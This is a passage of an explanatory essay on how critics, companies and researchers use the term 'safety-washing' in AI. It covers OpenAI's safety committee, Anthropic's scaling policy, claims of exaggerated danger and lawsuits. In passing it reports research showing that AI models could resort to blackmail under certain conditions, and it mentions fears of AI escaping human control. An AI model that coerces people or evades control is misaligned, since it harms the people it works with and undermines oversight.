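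Yew and Judge (2025) explain a similar choice of words in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They discuss "fairwashing" and "privacy washing" but prefer to write about "framing", because a charge of washing can depend on showing that somebody exaggerated or hid what a practice does, whereas a frame only directs attention to one part of it. For instance, OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic have both described testing AI for dangers as "nascent", and the chief executive gave this as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early. Even if the tests are useful, this frame may help to delay a law. Yew and Judge both have posts at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which does alignment research, so this criticism comes partly from inside the field.

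Ethicists also had an older term, "ethics washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, says under that heading that companies tend to favour words like "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" over the language of justice.

Other critics of the Bletchley agenda had different complaints. Dobbe regretted that the guest list left out many people whom AI already harms, but the summit did admit some critics. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, warned the ministers and executives there that they risked entrenching a handful of companies. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Peta Masters suggested that frontier developers gain by mystifying non-specialists. According to AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn*, Meredith Whittaker, president of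 the messaging app Signal, had mocked an earlier statement about extinction as tech leaders overpromising their product. Her complaint is close to the opposite of a charge of safety-washing, because she accused companies of making AI sound more dangerous than it is.

### Replies from people who worry about catastrophe

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its risks, judged the same summit a success in *On the UK Summit*. Governments had promised two more summits, and the biggest AI companies, "even Meta", had produced safety policies. Where Dobbe expected companies' testing to protect them, Mowshowitz welcomed their policies because outsiders could now compare them and press for better ones, or for government action.

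Dobbe had complained that catastrophe got too much attention, but others accused a summit of public relations for giving it too little. Ginis, a professor of mathematics, physics and AI in Brussels, wrote that a later meeting, apparently the one in Paris in February 2025, was all "PR and power struggles". He compared it to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which the world ignores an approaching catastrophe for economic and political reasons.

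The *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts produced for the Paris summit, gives a more technical reason for doubting that existing safety methods are enough. Dobbe's brief responds to the report and summarises its case. The report includes loss of control among the risks of general-purpose AI, and says these systems are unusually hard to manage because they have a very wide range of uses, their developers don't understand how they work, and they increasingly act and plan on their own. It points to system safety approaches, though not in its executive summary or recommendations, and says that the technical methods for managing AI's risks offer none of the numerical risk estimates or guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. Listing the hazards of a system that has no fixed purpose and may pursue plans nobody gave it is much harder than listing those of a reactor, whose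 purpose is known.

Dobbe accepts most of these facts and concludes that people should stop relying on such systems for critical work. Doing so would prevent many accidents. But if companies build the systems anyway, someone will need ways to deal with them, which alignment researchers are trying to find.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject part of each side's position and would judge each effort on its merits. They define AI safety as preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, and regret the tendency to limit it to future catastrophes and the growing habit of treating it as a branch of safety engineering. Their definition includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy, as the ethicists want. It also includes research on extinction that doesn't use engineering methods.

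Some people share both the engineers' view of systems and the fear of catastrophe. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the alignment researcher David Krueger describes people plugging AI components into everything when they don't understand the components and can't see many of the parts. Krueger expects "a big mess where all sorts of things can pop out", possibly including ways around the limits of today's models. Before Bletchley, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had similarly argued in a Science editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, that only an approach covering both technology and society could limit the "current and potential dangers" of advanced AI.

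This approach was on the programme of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) summarises a session there whose central argument was that AI systems fail because of the institutions, economies and politics around them as well as technical flaws. One of the hosts was Virginia Dignum, who had reportedly threatened in 2019 to leave the EU's expert group over its section on long-term risks.

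## Use by journalists, companies and officials

"Safety-washing" rarely appears in the press. A limited search found one news article, from May 2024, whose writer applies the word to AI, and none that quotes an executive, an official or anyone else using it. Searching each outlet's archive might find more. Journalists have reported the accusation itself many times, but they and the people they quote use other words, such as "window dressing" or "veneer". "Ethics washing" caught on faster and had appeared in a newspaper by April 2019.

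### OpenAI's safety committee

In May 2024, both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned within days of each other. Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever left "confident" that the company would build a safe and beneficial general AI. Jan Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Journalists were still quoting that line in July.

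Within a week, Salib (2024) wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that OpenAI and its competitors were racing to make their systems as capable and autonomous as possible. The words "no longer" imply that OpenAI used to take safety seriously, so the accusation is one of neglect, which counts as safety-washing only if the company still claims to care about safety.

OpenAI continued to claim a commitment to safety. At the end of May 2024, it announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical decisions for all its projects. Morris (2024) noted in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would lead the committee himself, weeks after OpenAI dismantled its old safety team.

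Tim Keary used the word in Techopedia's *Why Safety Will Lose Out in OpenAI’s Race to AGI*, published a day after the announcement, around 28 or 29 May. He wrote that it would take more than "safety-washing its public image" to remove doubts about OpenAI's commitment to responsible AI. He didn't define the word, but readers who knew "greenwashing" could have worked it out. Ren and colleagues' benchmark study came out two months later, so he can't have taken the word from its title. He doesn't mention the forum posts.

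Some of Keary's evidence concerns safety, such as the resignations and the committee being made up of insiders. But he also cites a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down an offer to record one, and copyright lawsuits by The New York Times and several novelists. None of the four groups who argue about AI safety would normally call those safety problems. Keary was accusing OpenAI of looking more responsible than it was, which is closer to ethics washing. The committee was also only a day old, so nobody could yet say whether it had any power.

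Keary also quoted Muddu Sudhakar, chief executive of the software company Aisera, who said that OpenAI wanted more control over "the message" and wanted to show it was serious. He described much the same behaviour as Keary did but thought the committee made sense.

In July, The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* called two more of the company's announcements "defensive window dressing", a near-synonym for "safety-washing" in plain English. In one, OpenAI said it would work with Los Alamos National Laboratory on using AI models safely in biological research, and repeatedly mentioned the laboratory's safety record. Ninan and Clegg had found construction companies similarly associating themselves with well-regarded pioneers. The other announcement introduced an internal scale for tracking progress towards general AI, which is an odd choice of window dressing for safety because such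 a scale measures capabilities.

The article's better evidence came from The Washington Post. An unnamed employee said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the product was safe to launch. One spokesperson replied that the launch of GPT-4o "didn't cut corners", but another representative admitted that the company had compressed the safety review into one week and was rethinking its methods. The admission is stronger evidence than the complaint because the company had no reason to invent it. OpenAI told The Verge that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

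A milder accusation followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on how it tests models for severe dangers. The new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The word "quietly" makes this partly a complaint about appearances, though Adler found the change in a document OpenAI had published. He was also "overall happy" to see the update, and pointed out that nobody had strictly required it.

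### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has long presented itself as the AI company that puts safety first, which makes it an obvious target for accusations of safety-washing. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises. If a model could help somebody produce a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, it would pause training more powerful ones.

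The third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause, according to a CNN story carried by CP24 (2026). According to CBC News' *Anthropic, the AI company with a safety-first reputation*, the company still requires a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". But it will delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

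- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade governments to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
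- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A report from RAND, a research institute, had called the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

The announcement also describes something very like safety-washing, without using the term. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, and wrote that it could have defined them to make compliance easy. It decided not to because this would undermine the policy's "intended spirit". Outsiders would have found such easy definitions much harder to notice than an openly weaker promise.

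Anthropic replaced the old commitments with public goals and said it would grade its own progress towards them. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, but none of Anthropic's models met the conditions at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has sections on how to select reviewers and what access they get.

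Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised AI companies the year before for borrowing engineering terms, was harsher in comments published by the AI Now Institute. She said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, because it no longer served the company's interests. She called the change a strategic announcement to show that the company was "open for business".

The timing both helps and hurts her case. In the same week, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until Friday to remove its restrictions on military use or lose a $200 million contract. CP24 said it wasn't clear that the two events were related. Its source said Anthropic refused to give way on AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. That refusal is odd for a company that mainly wants to look open for business, although $200 million is a small sum for a company that investors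 had recently valued at $380 billion.

Calling the old policy a "veneer" also understates what it did. To comply with it, Anthropic developed filters that block content useful for chemical and biological weapons, and had them running by May 2025. Khlaaf could reply that the filters don't address the harms she thinks the company neglected from the start, such as everyday chatbot errors. People had also used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to commit fraud, steal data from the Mexican government and try to write malware.

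If Khlaaf is right, the misleading document was the one from 2023, and the February announcement ended some safety-washing. For more than two years, Anthropic got credit for a promise to pause that it withdrew before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been hardest. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead", but rivals were racing in 2023 too. Anthropic answers that it had expected its example to start a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, but governments did less than Anthropic had hoped. This makes the original promise look overoptimistic, but it isn't evidence of bad faith.

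### "Safety" as a brand

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology figures published the MisAnthropic Statement. They complained that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had signed the statement, and described a disconnect between Anthropic's "safety" branding and its conduct.

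Hendrycks directs the center, but the statement's accusation differs from the one he and his co-authors made in the 2024 benchmark study. It is much closer to Vaintrob's idea of a company that exaggerates how much it cares about safety. Readers who have never seen the word "safety-washing" can understand this from the phrase "safety branding".

In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) listed Nobel and Turing Award winners among the signatories, along with Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos. Wolf has a commercial interest, because Hugging Face is a platform for sharing open models and Anthropic doesn't release any. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of a leading advocate of "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Someone with that view is unlikely to share the Center for AI Safety's fears. But a reader doesn't have to believe Anthropic's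 warnings to see that they are hard to reconcile with what it is building.

Journalists made similar complaints that month, mostly about the future. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the "illusion" would be harder to maintain once Anthropic answered to shareholders. McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics thought going public would test the company's commitment to safety. Nolan (2026) described the company in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* as losing allies who had helped make it.

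Ann Lipton, a law professor and one of Tangermann's sources, said that real power over the company lies with its founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its mission. If so, ordinary shareholders have less influence than Tangermann implied, but the public has little protection either. Lipton concluded that you either trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests or you don't. Another source, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about the dangers of AI, expected little from the trust because it has no authority over day-to-day decisions.

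### Exaggerated danger

A company can also mislead people about safety by overstating how dangerous AI is, perhaps to impress investors or to get laws that hurt its rivals. This differs from safety-washing, but headlines can blur the two. On 28 September 2026, Axios ran the headline *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026). Uljan Sharka, the founder of Domyn, meant that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerated how dangerous their products were, but someone who read only the headline would probably assume that the products were less safe than the companies claimed.

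Sharka said that the technology had plateaued and that AI companies trained their systems to behave in frightening ways. In his view, talk of doom was meant to prop up their valuations before they went public and to give them time to build AI that matched the hype. The EU chose Domyn, recently valued at $2 billion, to build an open-source frontier model. Domyn sells systems that customers own and control, so it gains if they think its American competitors are dishonest.

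Sharka based this view on his years of building AI systems, which he compared to "digital books" that do what people tell them to. His claim that AI had plateaued is wrong, as AI was advancing very quickly in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their fears are real and come from private tests and from models Sharka has never seen. Outsiders can't fully check this, but some of the evidence is public. For example, Anthropic has published research showing that its own models could resort to blackmail under certain conditions.

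In 2019, when OpenAI had little to sell, it warned that its language model GPT-2 might be dangerous, and some critics called the warnings a publicity stunt. Nolan (2025) recalls this criticism in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, an article about OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, who accused the company of misrepresenting how it had approached the GPT-2 launch.

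In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about his reservations about AI. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, whose reporter had heard Clark give the essay as a speech, describes it as sincere. The article also argues that a sophisticated strategy for capturing the federal government wouldn't involve making an enemy of it. Sacks himself complained that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as a foe of the Trump administration.

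A year later, Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety was a risk. In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the company expected this stance might bring "heightened scrutiny" or disproportionate regulation. Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is only modest evidence that its safety warnings harmed Anthropic.

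The suspicion about regulation is more plausible when a safety rule would hurt a company's competitors. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick argued on the technology blog Techdirt that Anthropic claimed to oppose a ban on such models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from restrictions on open ones whether or not it also believes in them. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it gains chip customers when more companies run their own models.

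In September 2026, Elon Musk said that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI say their models are very dangerous, "I think we should believe them," although he had founded a rival company, xAI, and had reason to call their warnings hype. Legum (2026) was more skeptical in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, written after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Legum found Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

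Legum's observation fits either charge. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, a company that warns about it and carries on is doing less for safety than its words suggest. If AI is much less dangerous, the warnings are misleading. Readers can't tell from the observation which is true, because both charges describe the same behaviour by the company and differ on how dangerous AI is.

One of Amodei's proposals became more concrete. He had asked AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Legum thought it was unclear what that would look like. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR company hardware, office space and internal tools in October. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in categories it defines,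 and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

### Deception in court

Officials who accuse AI companies of overstating their products' safety have a legal term for it, "deception". On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. No court has ruled on the allegations. Neely, a former lawyer who advises companies on AI, emphasises that the states' theory concerns what OpenAI said about its product, not whether the product is dangerous. The states will probably have to argue about both, since a court can't decide whether a safety claim was misleading without considering how safe the product was.

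This is Vaintrob's other kind of safety-washing, a false impression that a product is safe, and it may be easier to prove than a false impression that a company cares about safety. Under American consumer-protection law, a statement is generally deceptive if it was likely to mislead an ordinary customer, even if the speaker sincerely believed it. The states therefore may not need to show what OpenAI's leaders thought about safety, which Keary and Khlaaf could only infer from the outside. They do need to identify particular statements and show that customers would have cared about them, so a company that gave only a vague impression of responsibility might avoid liability, even if that impression was misleading.

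## How the meaning differs from group to group

People who use "safety-washing" agree that it means creating a false impression of safety, but they disagree about who creates that impression and what would count as real safety. The table compares the four fullest accounts, with Tim Keary's 2024 article about OpenAI as the example from the press. Most of these writers left part of their meaning unstated, so some entries are inferred from their examples.

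| | The accused | The misrepresentation | Real safety | Need for intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholl | People and projects that claim to help with alignment | How "alignment-friendly" they are | General AI that people can keep safe | Not stated; he thought deception typical of greenwashing, but some greenwashers sincere |
| Vaintrob | Companies working on AI capabilities | How safe a product or practice is, or how much a company prioritises safety | Mainly a lower risk of existential catastrophe | Not in her definition, though most of her examples imply a motive |
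| Ren and colleagues | Researchers, companies and applicants for grants | Greater capabilities, presented as greater safety | Improvement beyond what comes with greater capabilities | No |
| Dobbe | Politicians and companies behind the "frontier model" agenda | A focus on superintelligence, and methods that only make a model's output more acceptable | Finding hazards in the whole system and designing them out | Not stated |
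| Keary | OpenAI | Its image as a responsible company | Not stated; his evidence included copyright lawsuits | Implied |

Only Ren and colleagues deal with intent directly. Their introduction defines safetywashing more loosely than their abstract does. In the introduction, it happens when people mistake a technique for safety research even though it helps safety no more than it helps other properties. By that definition, safetywashing can happen even if the researcher claimed nothing about safety.

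Alignment researchers still disagree about whether "safety-washing" implies dishonesty. Some hear the word as an attack on a person's motives and would rather say that a colleague's research is mistaken. Others apply it to people who believe in their work but whose reasoning has drifted towards whatever suits their employer. They point out that scientists at tobacco companies didn't have to think of themselves as liars either. Many readers will take the accusation as a charge of dishonesty even when it doesn't depend on intent.

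### The reversal over bias and catastrophe

In January 2023, Vaintrob wrote that one way of safety-washing is to use "safety" to mean that an AI is unbiased and not hateful. Ten months later, Dobbe applied the term to a policy agenda built around existential risk, the danger that most worried Vaintrob. Dobbe complained that the agenda drew attention away from harms AI was already doing, which were roughly what Vaintrob had treated as a distraction.

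Vaintrob and Dobbe both accuse people of taking up a convenient danger and calling that safety. In Vaintrob's account the danger is sexism, which a developer may find easier to work on, and in Dobbe's it is a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

Their objections aren't exact opposites, though. Vaintrob objected to calling work on bias "safety", not to the work itself. In a footnote, she described safety as one of several ethical concerns about AI, and probably not the most popular. Dobbe objected to the subject as well as the label, because he found the superintelligence scenarios baseless.

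Industry usage is evidence against Vaintrob's view on bias. *Brainrot* (2026), which maps what AI companies and technical researchers include in safety, found that discrimination and hate speech had always been a primary safety concern in the development of generative AI. A company that calls its hate-speech filters "safety" is using the word as its industry normally does, so a critic would need further evidence that the company meant to mislead.

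The benchmark study also counts against Vaintrob's example, for a different reason. Ren and colleagues treated a capabilities correlation below 40% as low. The correlation was 28.5% for CrowS-Pairs, a test of American stereotypes, and 33.2% for Discrim-Eval, in which a model makes decisions such as who should get a loan or an organ transplant. They concluded that the bias benchmarks they tested were generally not prone to safetywashing, whereas tests of alignment with human preferences were highly prone to it. By their definition, Vaintrob's example is among the work least open to the charge.

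Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "safety-washing" much as Dobbe does. They want "AI safety" to cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and they warn that if safety means only preventing future catastrophes, developers can talk about it while resisting effective regulation. They cite a 2023 article by Perrigo, but the citation doesn't show whether Perrigo used the term "safety-washing" or only described the practice.

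They also worry that if AI safety became a branch of safety engineering, a developer could claim to be committed to it while ignoring research that doesn't use engineering methods. That would include research on harm from autonomous AI agents, a kind of harm they think has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. If they are right, a company could use Dobbe's own standard to safety-wash.

### Three cases

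None of these writers discussed the following cases, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions and examples. Keary's article says too little about safety to support a verdict.

If a company trained a larger model and reported its higher score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, as progress in safety, Ren and colleagues would almost certainly call this safetywashing. They found that scores on the test tracked capabilities about as closely as maths scores on the SAT track those on the ACT, two American college admission tests designed to measure similar things. To rebut the charge, the company would have to show that the score rose more than the model's greater capabilities would predict.

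Vaintrob's verdict would depend on what the company let people conclude. If it said only that the new model repeats fewer misconceptions, it would be telling the truth. If it had only used more computing power but offered the score as a sign that it prioritized safety, she would probably object. Scholl would probably object too if the company used the score to argue that the project was good for alignment.

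Dobbe would reject the claim even if the company hadn't built a larger model. If a new training method raised the score and left capabilities unchanged, Ren and colleagues would have to count that as differential safety progress. Dobbe would still see only a more reliable model, and he would want to know who was relying on its answers and for what.

A company might respond to worries about catastrophe by pointing to its filters for hate speech. Vaintrob would probably call this safety-washing, since it is close to an example she gave. But she accepted that work on bias can be practice for preventing catastrophe, so the company would have a defence if it could explain how its filters would help control a more dangerous system. Scholl would probably take the same view, because a filter by itself is little evidence of whether a project helps with alignment.

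If a company answered a question about catastrophic risk by pointing to its hate-speech filter, Ren and colleagues probably wouldn't call it safety-washing. Their definition covers presenting capability gains as safety progress, not giving an irrelevant answer, and a filter doesn't make a model more capable. They didn't test hate-speech filters, but the related tests of bias had low correlations with capabilities.

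Dobbe would probably also accuse the company of safety-washing, though not for neglecting catastrophe. He regarded hate speech as a real harm, but he would object that a filter is safety programmed into software, a "veneer" that leaves out how people use the chatbot. Vaintrob would want serious work on catastrophe, while Dobbe would want an analysis of how the chatbot contributes to hatred in practice.

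Suppose a company publishes a detailed policy on catastrophic risk while its chatbot often makes harmful errors, for example about drug doses. Heidy Khlaaf criticised Anthropic partly on these grounds. Dobbe would very probably call it safety-washing, because the policy earns the company a reputation for safety while its product harms people. In his 2025 policy brief, he rejected the defence that such harms are "unintended" when they come from foreseeable malfunctions.

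Vaintrob would ask whether the policy could stop a release. If it could, the company would be telling the truth about its concern for catastrophe, and the chatbot's errors would be a separate fault. But her definition also covers false impressions of a product, so the company would be safety-washing if it used the policy to suggest that the chatbot's medical answers were safe. Scholl's definition would apply only if the policy made the company look more useful to alignment than it was.

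No one in this case presents greater capabilities as greater safety, so it falls outside Ren and colleagues' definition. They might even defend the company's priorities, since a larger model will probably make fewer factual errors but contain more information useful for building weapons.

The company couldn't satisfy everyone by changing its priorities. If it moved its staff from catastrophic risks to everyday errors and still called their work "safety", Dobbe would have less reason to object and Vaintrob would have more. It would do better to name the danger each time. People holding any of the four views could agree on how to check a claim that a filter blocks nine in ten hateful replies, even if they disagreed about how much it mattered.

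### Studies of the word "safety"

Researchers have studied "safety" more closely than "safety-washing". Their work would explain why the meaning of "safety-washing" changed if it showed that the people using the term had changed their idea of safety between 2022 and 2024, or that a different group had adopted the term, and why.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) borrows the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued that words for harm tend to spread over time, outwards to new kinds of harm and downwards to milder ones. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by more powerful children against less powerful ones. The word later spread outwards to adults at work and messages online, and downwards to acts that were neither repeated nor intended.

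Fearnley and Habli compared the definition of safety used in safety science with statements by governments, research institutes and AI researchers. In safety science, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI, "safety" has expanded to include systemic injustice and existential risk, as well as harms less severe than injury and trauma, such as harm to emotional wellbeing. For example, Britain's AI Safety Institute treated a system's influence on democracy as relevant to safety. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change mainly to the technology, since a chatbot can make a lonely person more dependent or depressed in ways that older machines couldn't. They don't say whether the change is for the better.

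Fearnley and Habli's examples show that people now use "safety" very broadly, but they are weaker evidence that its meaning in AI has spread, because the baseline comes from other industries. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, people have defined AI safety in terms of catastrophe for as long as the phrase has existed. If so, nobody stretched an engineers' definition of AI safety to include extinction. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that some of the change they describe comes from moving between safety in general and AI safety.

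Concept creep helps explain why the accusation is so easy to make. The more harms "safety" covers, the easier it is for a company to be safe in one sense and dangerous in another. But it doesn't explain why "safety-washing" changed its target, because Vaintrob and Dobbe were both resisting the spread of the word "safety" by trying to keep something out of it. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas made a similar complaint without accusing anyone of safety-washing. He said the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched the concept to "pretty much all values under the sun".

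Fearnley and Habli also use "safetywashing" and cite Ren and colleagues for it. They faithfully repeat the definition about capabilities but put the term to a new use, warning against erasing the boundaries between AI safety and fields such as AI ethics. Ren and colleagues' benchmark study gives little support for that warning, because its three main bias tests had low correlations with capabilities.

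*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. The researchers searched the companies' websites for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and analysed 75 documents. They used critical discourse analysis, which looks at how language gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements seem normal. Two of the researchers developed a set of labels by coding sample documents, and one then applied the labels to the whole collection.

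They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would answer for actual harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law for AI, and Anthropic wanted any regulation to be as "surgical" as possible. Anthropic also compared AI testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. Dobbe accused AI companies of ignoring the methods of these same industries.

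The documents discuss dangers ranging from biased output to biological weapons. This may help explain how the same company can attract both Vaintrob's accusation and Dobbe's, since it claims to address both kinds of danger and critics can doubt either claim. But De and colleagues treated the documents as a single body, so they can't show that companies changed what they meant by "safety". They also didn't compare what companies wrote with what the companies did, as an accusation of washing requires. Their own definition of safety included accountability from the start, which made it likely that they would find the companies' version lacking.

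*Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, by Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, tracks word use over time in 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025. In the 2024 articles, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times, while "ethics" and related words appeared seven times. The article that used "ethics" most was about a new compliance officer, and the word appeared only in the title of his previous job at Uber.

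OpenAI's mentions of safety rose about fivefold in 2023 and 2024. Scholl had already proposed his term by then, so the rise can't have prompted it, but it may help to explain why critics then took up the term. Once a company describes its good behaviour as "safety", "ethics washing" no longer matches the company's own language. This is the best explanation in these studies for a change in who used the term, but it relies on yearly totals from one company, which would also rise if OpenAI simply published more.

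Harding and Kirk-Giannini asked what "AI safety" should mean, drawing on research papers, definitions and the mission statements of organisations in the field. They used conceptual engineering, a philosophical method that judges a concept by how well it serves a purpose. In their view, a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central research projects belong together and help reduce harm from AI. They concluded that their broad definition did better on both counts than one limited to catastrophe or to engineering. One of their recommendations was that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

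Their most useful idea for understanding "safety-washing" is that the concept people think they are using can differ from the one that guides them. Many researchers would agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, but treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Vaintrob and Dobbe could likewise accept the same definition and still disagree about which companies were safety-washing. This accounts for their disagreement without assuming that anyone's idea of safety changed.

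The argument would continue under the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, but people who disagree about the chance of extinction will disagree about that too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe won't turn out to deserve priority. Under their definition, a company that filters hate speech could truthfully say that it works on AI safety. To call this safety-washing, Vaintrob would have to show that the company had led people to believe it was doing more than that.
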